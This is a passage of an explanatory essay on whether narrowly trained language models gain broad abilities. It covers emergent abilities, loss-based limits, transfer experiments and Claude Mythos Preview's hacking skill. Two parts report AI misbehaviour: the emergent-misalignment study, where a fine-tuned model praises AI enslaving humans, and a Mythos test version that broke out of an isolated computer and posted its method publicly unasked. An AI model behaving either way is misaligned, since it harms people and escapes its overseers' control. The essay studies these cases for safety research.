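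The egg and ferry examples show only that broad abilities would help with prediction. A network might memorise common sums instead, or stop improving before it learned to subtract. Researchers need experiments to find out whether real networks acquire these abilities.

### From product reviews to GPT-3

In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the network's internal activity whether a review was favourable, and found that most of this information was concentrated in one of the network's 4,096 units. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. The researchers could also make the network write a positive or negative review by fixing that unit's value.

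OpenAI said in its announcement that the team was "very surprised" that the network had learned the concept of sentiment by predicting characters. The reason is fairly clear in hindsight, since a customer who hated a blender will probably go on to complain about it, and a network that keeps track of the customer's opinion can predict the text better. The ability was unplanned but closely related to the training data, and nothing in the experiment suggested that a network trained on reviews would learn unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

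GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, was trained with the same objective on much broader data, about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford and colleagues tested it on tasks without training it on any of them, by writing prompts that the answer would naturally continue. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article.

GPT-2's results were uneven. On a test of questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 example questions. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. On a standard scale for French-to-English translation, it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. Even so, the French result surprised the researchers, because they had filtered out pages in other languages,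 leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text.

Someone who accepts step 3, that skills do not transfer to other tasks, could reply that GPT-2 *had* trained on translation. Its developers had tried to remove French from the training data, but the remaining pages included English sentences that quoted a French phrase and then explained it. Radford and colleagues would agree, since they hypothesized that a large enough model learns the tasks people happen to demonstrate in writing. But if that is right, "trained only to predict text" leaves out most of what the model practised, and its developers cannot list what is missing.

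GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. With examples, it got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit additions, but fewer than 10% of five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating the answers incorrectly rather than misremembering them.

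By then the researchers expected some of this. The GPT-3 paper argued that learning from examples in the prompt might improve steadily with model size, because prediction did. GPT-3 did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and the paper suggested that the cause might be the model's design, which reads only from left to right. Two years later, Google's PaLM weakened that explanation by doing better than chance with the same left-to-right reading and three times as many parameters.

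### The dispute over sudden abilities

That result comes from "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. They collected dozens of emergent abilities, meaning abilities that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, for example, models with up to about ten billion parameters did little better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better.

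This is a problem for step 5, the claim that tests would reveal general ability before it caused harm. If abilities appear without warning, a developer could test one model, find nothing dangerous, and then train a somewhat larger model that is dangerous.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and each step has the same independent chance p of being right. The chance of finishing the task is then p¹⁰.

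| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A tester who gives credit for each step sees steady progress, while one who marks only the final answer sees almost none until p reaches about 0.8. The rate of correct final answers then rises from 11% to 60% as p goes from 0.8 to 0.95. With only a hundred questions, the second tester would probably score the first model in the table at zero, although its true success rate is slightly higher.

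Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they measured how far each answer was from the right one instead of marking it right or wrong. They also examined the reported jumps in BIG-Bench, a large set of language model tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

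Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact matching might hide gradual progress, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Some jumps may remain even when the score is changed. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until the prediction loss fell below a certain level, even with a smooth score.

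The harsh score is often the right one for judging misuse risk. A chemical synthesis that goes wrong at the ninth step yields no product, even if the first eight went well. But people who want to cause harm can try again. At p = 0.8, a single attempt succeeds 11% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 90%. If failed attempts use few resources and a success is easy to recognise, a model becomes useful to these people well before its test score looks impressive.

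### Why smooth progress can still surprise people

Forecasters could predict the table's last column by extending the trend in p from a series of small models, but only if they also knew how many steps the task takes. A model with p = 0.95 finishes a ten-step task 60% of the time and a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, and a model that detects its mistakes can recover from them.

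Researchers also can't plot a curve for an ability that no one has thought to test. OpenAI's researchers could plot GPT-3's progress at addition because someone had written addition questions. They wouldn't have noticed an ability they hadn't imagined from the average loss, since a skill can account for as little as 0.002 of it.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but acknowledged that other abilities were harder to forecast. In one reasoning test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

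Outside forecasters have underestimated progress by wide margins. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time was about 7%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. By then, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text had scored 50.3%. Part of the error may have come from failing to predict what Google would choose to build, so it may overstate how badly people predict abilities from scale alone. A safety team still has to plan for uncertainty about both what developers will build and what abilities scale will produce.

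### Prediction loss as a measure of general ability

A model's loss might still measure its overall capability even if its individual abilities are hard to foresee. OpenAI's chief scientist made this case in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argues that most of the techniques modern AI uses for particular abilities harness the same thing, a predictor trained on a very large body of data. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models and proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as one in which a developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

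The figures are for *log-perplexity*, another name for the average of −ln p. Raschka (2026) stresses in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it measures prediction, not success at tasks. OpenAI calculates it on its own code, which it keeps out of training so that a model can't score well by memorising. In *gpt 4.5*, notes on how OpenAI built that model, a team member recalls the office joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

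Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reads approximate loss values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. These values mean that the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. A reader cannot tell from these numbers which tasks the last model can do that the first cannot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The GPT-4 programming forecast is only a partial exception, because it extended a trend on a known test.

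METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated in that time at once. If so, the faster fall came from OpenAI catching up, and the pace might not last.

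If perplexity is a general measure of ability, it should change along with other such measures, but it seems not to have. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, describes a later METR note reporting no corresponding break in two capability indexes. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which can raise test scores with little change in loss.

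Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for the change.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Kaplan accepts that loss forecasts well how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it doesn't account for the RL stage. A Chinese news report on the reply, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives the comparisons behind that objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports the same gap between GPT-4o and o3.

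| OpenAI model | Prediction loss | Combined capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly equal to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan also objects that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Finally, Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

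Ivanov tried to measure how much of the improvement in models' capabilities loss does not capture. For 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a capability index from the release date and the loss of the underlying pretrained model. The formula explains 90% of the variation in the index. With loss held fixed, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which partly answers critics who suspect that OpenAI's curve mainly reflects more code in the training data. The sample is small, and Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

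Loss therefore measures the progress of pretraining reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. How much that matters for step 5 depends on what RL adds. Raschka thinks pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model use it. If so, much of o3's advantage may already have been latent in a pretrained model no better at prediction than GPT-4o's, and a low score for GPT-4o would have reflected how little of its latent ability had been brought out. If RL instead created the advantage from nothing, the low score was accurate but went out of date as soon as OpenAI trained further.

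## Experiments that train on one domain and measure the others

Step 3 of the inference is the claim that what a model learns in training doesn't transfer to other tasks. Several groups have tested this by training a language model further on a single subject, usually mathematics, because a program can check the answers. Their conclusions differ, partly because they measured transfer differently.

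### A model trained on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy went through RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. Two others went through SFT on a larger model's solutions, filtered to those that ended in the right answer. One SFT copy learned from solutions with long passages of reasoning, and the other from solutions written with the larger model's "thinking" mode off.

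The team gave every copy twelve tests: four in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning, and four that need little reasoning. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

| Test | Before | After RL | After SFT on long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
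| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting made-up facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The RL copy improved on all twelve tests. SFT produced a similar gain in competition mathematics but made the model worse at programming and at all four tests that need little reasoning.

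To summarise such results in one number, Huan and colleagues define a *Transferability Index*. They first work out the relative gain on each test:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average these gains within each group of tests, then divide:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 means the model improved proportionally as much elsewhere as it did in mathematics. Zero means no transfer, and a negative index means the model got worse elsewhere. For other kinds of reasoning, the paper reports an index of 79.6 for the RL copy and 68.6 for the copy trained on long reasoning.

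### How one planning test produced most of the transfer

Recalculating the two indexes from the paper's own scores gives slightly different figures. The RL copy's relative gains on the four other reasoning tests were 0.35 in science, 0.37 in programming, 0.07 on the healthcare exams and 5.11 in planning, an average of 1.48. Its average gain in mathematics was 1.76, so its index is about 84. The same calculation gives about 86 for the copy trained on long reasoning, which puts SFT slightly ahead of RL. The paper's other four indexes match this calculation almost exactly, so the two differences probably come from an error or an earlier set of scores.

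The planning test, ACPBench, is the larger problem. The model started at only 10.7%, so its rise to 65.4% counts as a fivefold gain and far outweighs the results on the other three tests.

| Copy | Index for other reasoning, all four tests | Index without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 84 | 15 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 86 | −1 |
| SFT with "thinking" off | 742 | −25 |

The 742 exposes another weakness of the index. That copy learned little mathematics, so the calculation divides by a very small number.

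The jump in planning scores may reflect little improvement in planning itself. The team used only the multiple-choice questions from ACPBench, and the original model scored 10.7%, which is worse than random guessing if the questions had nine or fewer options. It was probably failing to answer in a form that the scoring software could read. All three fine-tuned copies scored between 65% and 69%, including the one that had barely improved at mathematics. The simplest explanation is that any fine-tuning on questions and answers taught the model to give a readable answer. Researchers could check this by including a few answered examples in the original model's prompt.

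Some of the apparent damage from SFT may have the same cause. HaluEval questions take a yes or no answer, so a score of 2.3% is far below what guessing would give. When asked to write a resignation email, the copy trained on long reasoning filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". A scorer looking for a single word could easily miss the answer in a response like that.

Some transfer remains when ACPBench is left out. The RL copy gained 15 points in science and 11 in programming without training on either. In percentage points, its average gain on the three remaining tests was about a third of its gain in mathematics. The index of 15 is lower because relative gains give more weight to tests with low starting scores, and the model started very low on the two AIME competitions.

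Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 existing models. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models they list have a negative index, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. The models' different starting points weaken this as evidence that RL preserves general ability better. Seven of the SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions, while all the RL models started from raw pretrained ones. A model that already follows instructions has more to lose, while a raw model can gain a lot just by learning to answer the question. The experiment on Qwen3-14B avoids this problem because every copy had the same starting point.

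### Two studies that found less transfer

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 existing RL models with the models their developers had started from. Models trained with RL on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 percentage points on mathematics tests and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on knowledge-heavy tests, such as medical and legal questions.

Individual models varied widely around those averages. Two of them used the same training method, Absolute Zero, on base models of different sizes. Outside the training domain, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 23 points and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 24. Answer format may have distorted some of these scores. A model trained on finance fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, where the possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so both scores are far below what guessing would produce.

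Because the existing models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained three copies by RL, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse at knowledge-heavy tasks. Its mathematics score rose by 3.13 points, while its overall score outside mathematics fell by 1.81. When the team repeated the mathematics training on a model from Meta's Llama family, the overall score outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points.

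Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used RL on more than 50,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models improved steadily on new mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competitions. Their gains in code and science were marginal, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. But the tests outside mathematics were small, with 164 programming problems, 200 science questions and 200 puzzles. For a model that gets about half of 200 questions right, chance alone moves the score by three or four points, so the study could easily have missed a modest transfer effect.

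The three experiments differ in several ways that could affect transfer.

| Experiment | Starting model | Length limit in RL training (tokens) | Tests outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Raw pretrained model, 14 billion parameters | About 16,000 | Eight, including ACPBench |
| Hu and colleagues | Model that had already learned from a reasoning model's solutions, 1.5 billion | 8,192 | Twelve, on code and knowledge |
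| Tan and colleagues | Raw and instruction-following models, 0.5 to 72 billion | 4,096 | Three small ones |

Differences between the starting models probably explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' model had already learned to reason at length, so it had less to gain from RL on mathematics. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues also trained raw pretrained models and found little transfer. Their models had the tightest limit on reasoning length during training, which may have limited what they learned, but nobody has varied that limit while holding everything else fixed.

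The choice of tests matters at least as much. Practice at algebra may help a model work through a program, but it doesn't teach the model which drugs interact. The results fit this explanation fairly well. The RL copy of Qwen3-14B gained 11 points in programming and under 3 on healthcare exams, and the models in *Breaking Barriers* gained in code but not in knowledge-heavy subjects. Step 3 therefore seems wrong for skills that use similar reasoning and roughly right for facts. With a mathematics model, tasks with long chains of checkable steps are a greater concern than those that depend on specialist knowledge the model lacks.

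Most of these models are small by current standards. In August 2026, Jin, Chen and colleagues reported a larger experiment in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*. They trained a model with 124 billion parameters to build interactive web applications. RL raised its score on one test of that skill by 14.4 points, and the paper reports that the benefits extended to tasks outside the training without harming the other abilities it tested. Some transfer is unsurprising, though, because building web applications involves interpreting a vague request, designing a page and writing working code, which makes it a much broader task than solving equations.

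### Games as training for language models

AlphaZero's networks learned nothing from chess that they could use elsewhere. Language models start with far more knowledge, and several groups have found that training them on simple games improves their scores in subjects with no obvious connection to games.

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on two games. In Snake, the model chose moves on a ten-by-ten board. In the other game, it saw two pictures of an object and judged whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The table gives the model's average scores on three groups of tests after different kinds of training on Snake.

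| Training | Mathematics with images | Counting and arithmetic in scenes of 3D objects | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| RL on Snake | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| RL on Snake with random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| SFT on Snake | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

In the control run with random moves, the model received the same boards and instructions and still had to answer in the required format, but the accuracy reward no longer depended on playing well. Its scores stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so the gains came from learning to choose good moves rather than from practice with the format alone.

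Most of the improvement was in the scenes of 3D objects, and very little in mathematics. The prompts contained hints that GPT-4o had written, such as advice to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. The model still improved without the hints, but by less.

Four models that other teams had trained from the same base on mathematical or visual reasoning scored between 76% and 83% on the scenes, which suggests that training on Snake wasn't essential. If such different kinds of training all raise the score to about the same level, the base model may already have been able to do much of the task and needed only training that encouraged careful reasoning.

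The evidence from text games has a similar pattern. SPIRAL, a 2025 method, trains a language model to play tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a trading game against itself, and rewards it only for winning. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL on the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with their own method, Stratagem. Stratagem multiplies the reward from each game by a score for how abstract the reasoning was, and adds a bonus if the reasoning developed during the game. GPT-4 judges both qualities.

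| Test | Original model | SPIRAL | Stratagem |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

Stratagem's improvement on AIME from 10% to 20% amounts to only three more correct answers, because the competition has 30 problems. The gains in programming and on MATH-500 are based on more questions.

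Answer format is a concern here too. In both the games and the mathematics tests, the model was told to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so playing the games also gave it practice with the format the mathematics tests required. Format doesn't explain the programming result as easily, because that test required only code.

Stratagem is also an imperfect test of a narrow objective, because GPT-4 rewarded the model for using ideas that are useful in mathematics, such as expected value and systematic lists of cases. In effect, the training optimised directly for transfer. SPIRAL's reward was closer to one for winning alone, and the model gained less on most tests.

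Feng and colleagues also trained the model on one game at a time, with the same GPT-4 judge. Training on tic-tac-toe alone raised its MATH-500 score to 76.4% and its programming score to 78.5%, about as much as training on all three games together did. Since tic-tac-toe involves no algebra or Python, it is much more likely that the training made the model apply what it already knew more carefully than that it taught the model either subject.

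### A mathematical skill learned from other subjects

Developers can also pass a skill from one model to another, and here the subject of the training prompts can be a poor guide to what the second model learns. *On-policy distillation* uses a stronger model as a teacher and a weaker one as a student. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

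log p(teacher) − log p(student)

where each p is the probability that model gives the token. If the signal is positive, training makes the token more likely. If it is negative, training makes it less likely. Nobody has to check whether the answer is right.

In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) used teachers strong at mathematics but gave the students prompts about other subjects. Students that practised only on code or science came close to their teacher's level in mathematics. They also improved on mathematics problems in Chinese and on long problems made by joining several shorter ones. Students given only instruction-following prompts gained mathematical skill as well. In the other direction, students that saw only mathematics prompts improved at programming.

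This broad transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. One student with 7 billion parameters ended up much weaker when trained by a teacher from a different base than by one from the same base, even though the teacher from the different base was better at mathematics. Students with unrelated teachers improved mostly in the subject of their prompts. Li and colleagues found that students' word choices grew steadily closer to those of a related teacher, but not to those of an unrelated one. They suggest that a related teacher shifts the student's behaviour as a whole.

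The quality of the teacher's answers mattered little. The researchers had each teacher attempt every mathematics problem four times, then trained students on different sets of these problems. Problems a student's teacher had never solved were as useful for training as those it had solved every time. The student seems to have learned a way of reasoning rather than particular solutions.

Transfer could also make a student worse. One mathematics teacher was weaker at science than its student, and the student's science score fell whether it trained on mathematics prompts or science prompts. When the researchers assigned two teachers to different subjects, the student became more like whichever teacher covered more of the prompts, and it did so in every subject.

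These experiments train a student to match its teacher, so the objective is only as narrow as the teacher. A developer could truthfully report training a student "only on science questions" and still miss its gain in mathematics. This undermines step 1, the claim that the objective is narrow, as much as step 3. Li and colleagues warn developers not to treat sorting prompts by subject as a strict boundary on capability or safety. Their evidence covers mathematics, code, science and following instructions. It doesn't show whether a skill such as hacking would also pass through harmless prompts, although the method gives no obvious reason why it wouldn't.

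### Whether training builds an ability or brings it out

None of these experiments shows whether later training builds a new ability or brings out a latent one, a question that also arose with OpenAI's o3. Qwen3-14B had already been trained on programs and science papers before it was trained on mathematics problems, so a higher programming score could result from either.

One way to investigate is to let the model try each problem many times. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is

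1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

Suppose training raises p, the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, from 0.05 to 0.6. That is a twelvefold increase, but the original model already had a 96% chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts, so training has made the model more reliable at something it could already do. If the original model had almost no chance in 64 attempts and the trained model often succeeds, training is more likely to have added a new ability.

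*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score, as percentages, before and after standard RL on mathematics.

| Model and test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 50.9 | 57.3 | 86.4 | 92.7 |
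| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 24.9 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 15.4 | 29.2 | 22.5 | 43.7 |

The first row fits the idea that RL brings out existing ability, since the model became more reliable without solving more problems overall. The Llama results look more like RL building new ability, since the model solved more problems in one attempt after RL than it had previously solved in 64. But 64 ordinary attempts are a fairly weak form of elicitation, because a model that habitually writes its answers in the wrong form could fail all of them and still be able to do the mathematics.

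These results come from training and testing on the same subject. To measure transfer, researchers would need to make the same comparison on tests in other subjects. Those tests would need open-ended answers, because a model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options is almost certain to be right at least once in 64 attempts.

In a better control, researchers would put equal effort into elicitation before and after the narrow training. To test whether RL on mathematics builds programming ability, they would give both the original model and the copy trained on mathematics the same worked programming examples, many attempts, and a small amount of fine-tuning on how to present an answer. If the two then scored similarly, the mathematics training had mostly brought out ability the model already had. If the trained copy stayed well ahead, the training had probably built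 new ability. A third copy, rewarded at random as in the Snake experiment, would show how much of any gain came from the training procedure itself.

Even that comparison is limited, because no amount of elicitation can prove that an ability was absent. Researchers could get closer by pretraining two identical models on text with all programming removed, training only one of them on mathematics, and then comparing how quickly each learns to program, but this would cost much more. An untrained network would be an even cleaner starting point in principle, but it would almost never produce a correct answer to reward.

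Whether training builds new abilities or only brings out existing ones matters most to a developer deciding whether to go ahead with narrow training. If training builds the abilities, stopping it would prevent the risk. If it only brings them out, the risk was already present in the starting model, and anyone with a copy of that model might get the same result by other means. The origin of an ability matters little to someone assessing the finished model, because a model that can now write working malware is dangerous whether mathematics training taught it the skill or only made it reliable.

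### Narrow training that changes disposition

The best-known case of narrow fine-tuning with broad effects concerns a model's disposition. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile. For example, it praised the idea of AI enslaving humans and gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

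Two control copies did not change in this way. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which was deceiving its user in the original examples but helping with a lesson in the security class examples.

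This result shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but it isn't evidence of a gain in capability. GPT-4o could already write a speech for a villain who wanted to enslave humanity. After fine-tuning, it produced similar material without being asked for a villain. The experiment measured how often the model gave such answers, whereas the mathematics and game experiments measured whether a model could solve problems it had previously got wrong.

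Evaluators therefore need different tests for the two kinds of change. To find a new capability, they have to elicit it. To find a change in disposition, they ask ordinary questions and count how often the model does something harmful unprompted. A model like Betley's could do badly on the disposition test without getting any better at finding flaws in software.

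## Hacking ability in general models: was it trained for or a by-product?

The researchers who ran the transfer experiments knew exactly what they had trained each model on, but with the most capable commercial models, only the developer knows. So when one of these models turns out to have a dangerous skill, outsiders can disagree about whether the developer trained it for that skill. One well-documented dispute concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from general release because it was so good at hacking.

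If training on programming made the model a good hacker, step 3 of the inference is wrong for a skill that could cause serious harm. If Anthropic trained it on hacking directly, the case isn't evidence of transfer, but it would show how little outsiders can tell about a model's training from its developer's description.

### What Mythos Preview could do

A hacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner never allowed. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to large technology companies and other organisations that maintain critical software so that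 they could fix such flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

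Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

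Anthropic discovered these abilities before any general release, as tests should allow (step 5). But its staff were already using earlier versions internally before they understood the risks. Anthropic's system card, the report it published with the model, describes a test in which a simulated user told one of these versions to break out of an isolated computer and message the researcher. The model did so, which showed a capability. It then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked, which is evidence about its disposition. Anthropic's routine tests had not revealed how severe such behaviour could be, because they imitated long sessions on networked computers poorly.

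### What Anthropic said about the cause

In a technical post published with the announcement, Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, wrote: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." The team attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The news summary *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* turned the team's denial into the stronger claim that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security-related tasks at all.

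A developer can truthfully say that it did not explicitly train a model to hack even if the training included security exercises. For example, it might have included some among thousands of programming tasks because they are good programming practice.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, offered a rival explanation soon after the announcement, suspecting that Mythos Preview was the first model to go through serious RL on attacking and defending software. Millidge calls this speculative and has no inside information, but thinks hacking is almost a perfect task for RL because there is a huge amount of free software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic also already had isolated computers and tools for training programming agents, and its safety evaluations had given it experience with hacking tests that it could turn into training tasks.

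These reasons show that training directly for hacking would have been easy and useful, but that was equally true for other leading developers. Millidge's remaining reason is specific to this model, in which Millidge saw huge gains in hacking, substantial ones in programming and smaller ones in most other areas. Millidge argues that a larger pretrained model usually brings broad but modest gains, whereas a sudden jump in one skill usually comes from RL aimed at that skill.

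The strong form of Millidge's explanation contradicts Anthropic's statement, but a weaker form, in which security exercises were a modest part of a much larger mix of programming tasks, does not.

### Whether the gains were concentrated in hacking

Percentages make it hard to compare gains on tests with different starting scores, so the table instead shows the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) for five tests. The first two sets of scores come from Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*, the third from the system card, the fourth from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), and the fifth from Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*.

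| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
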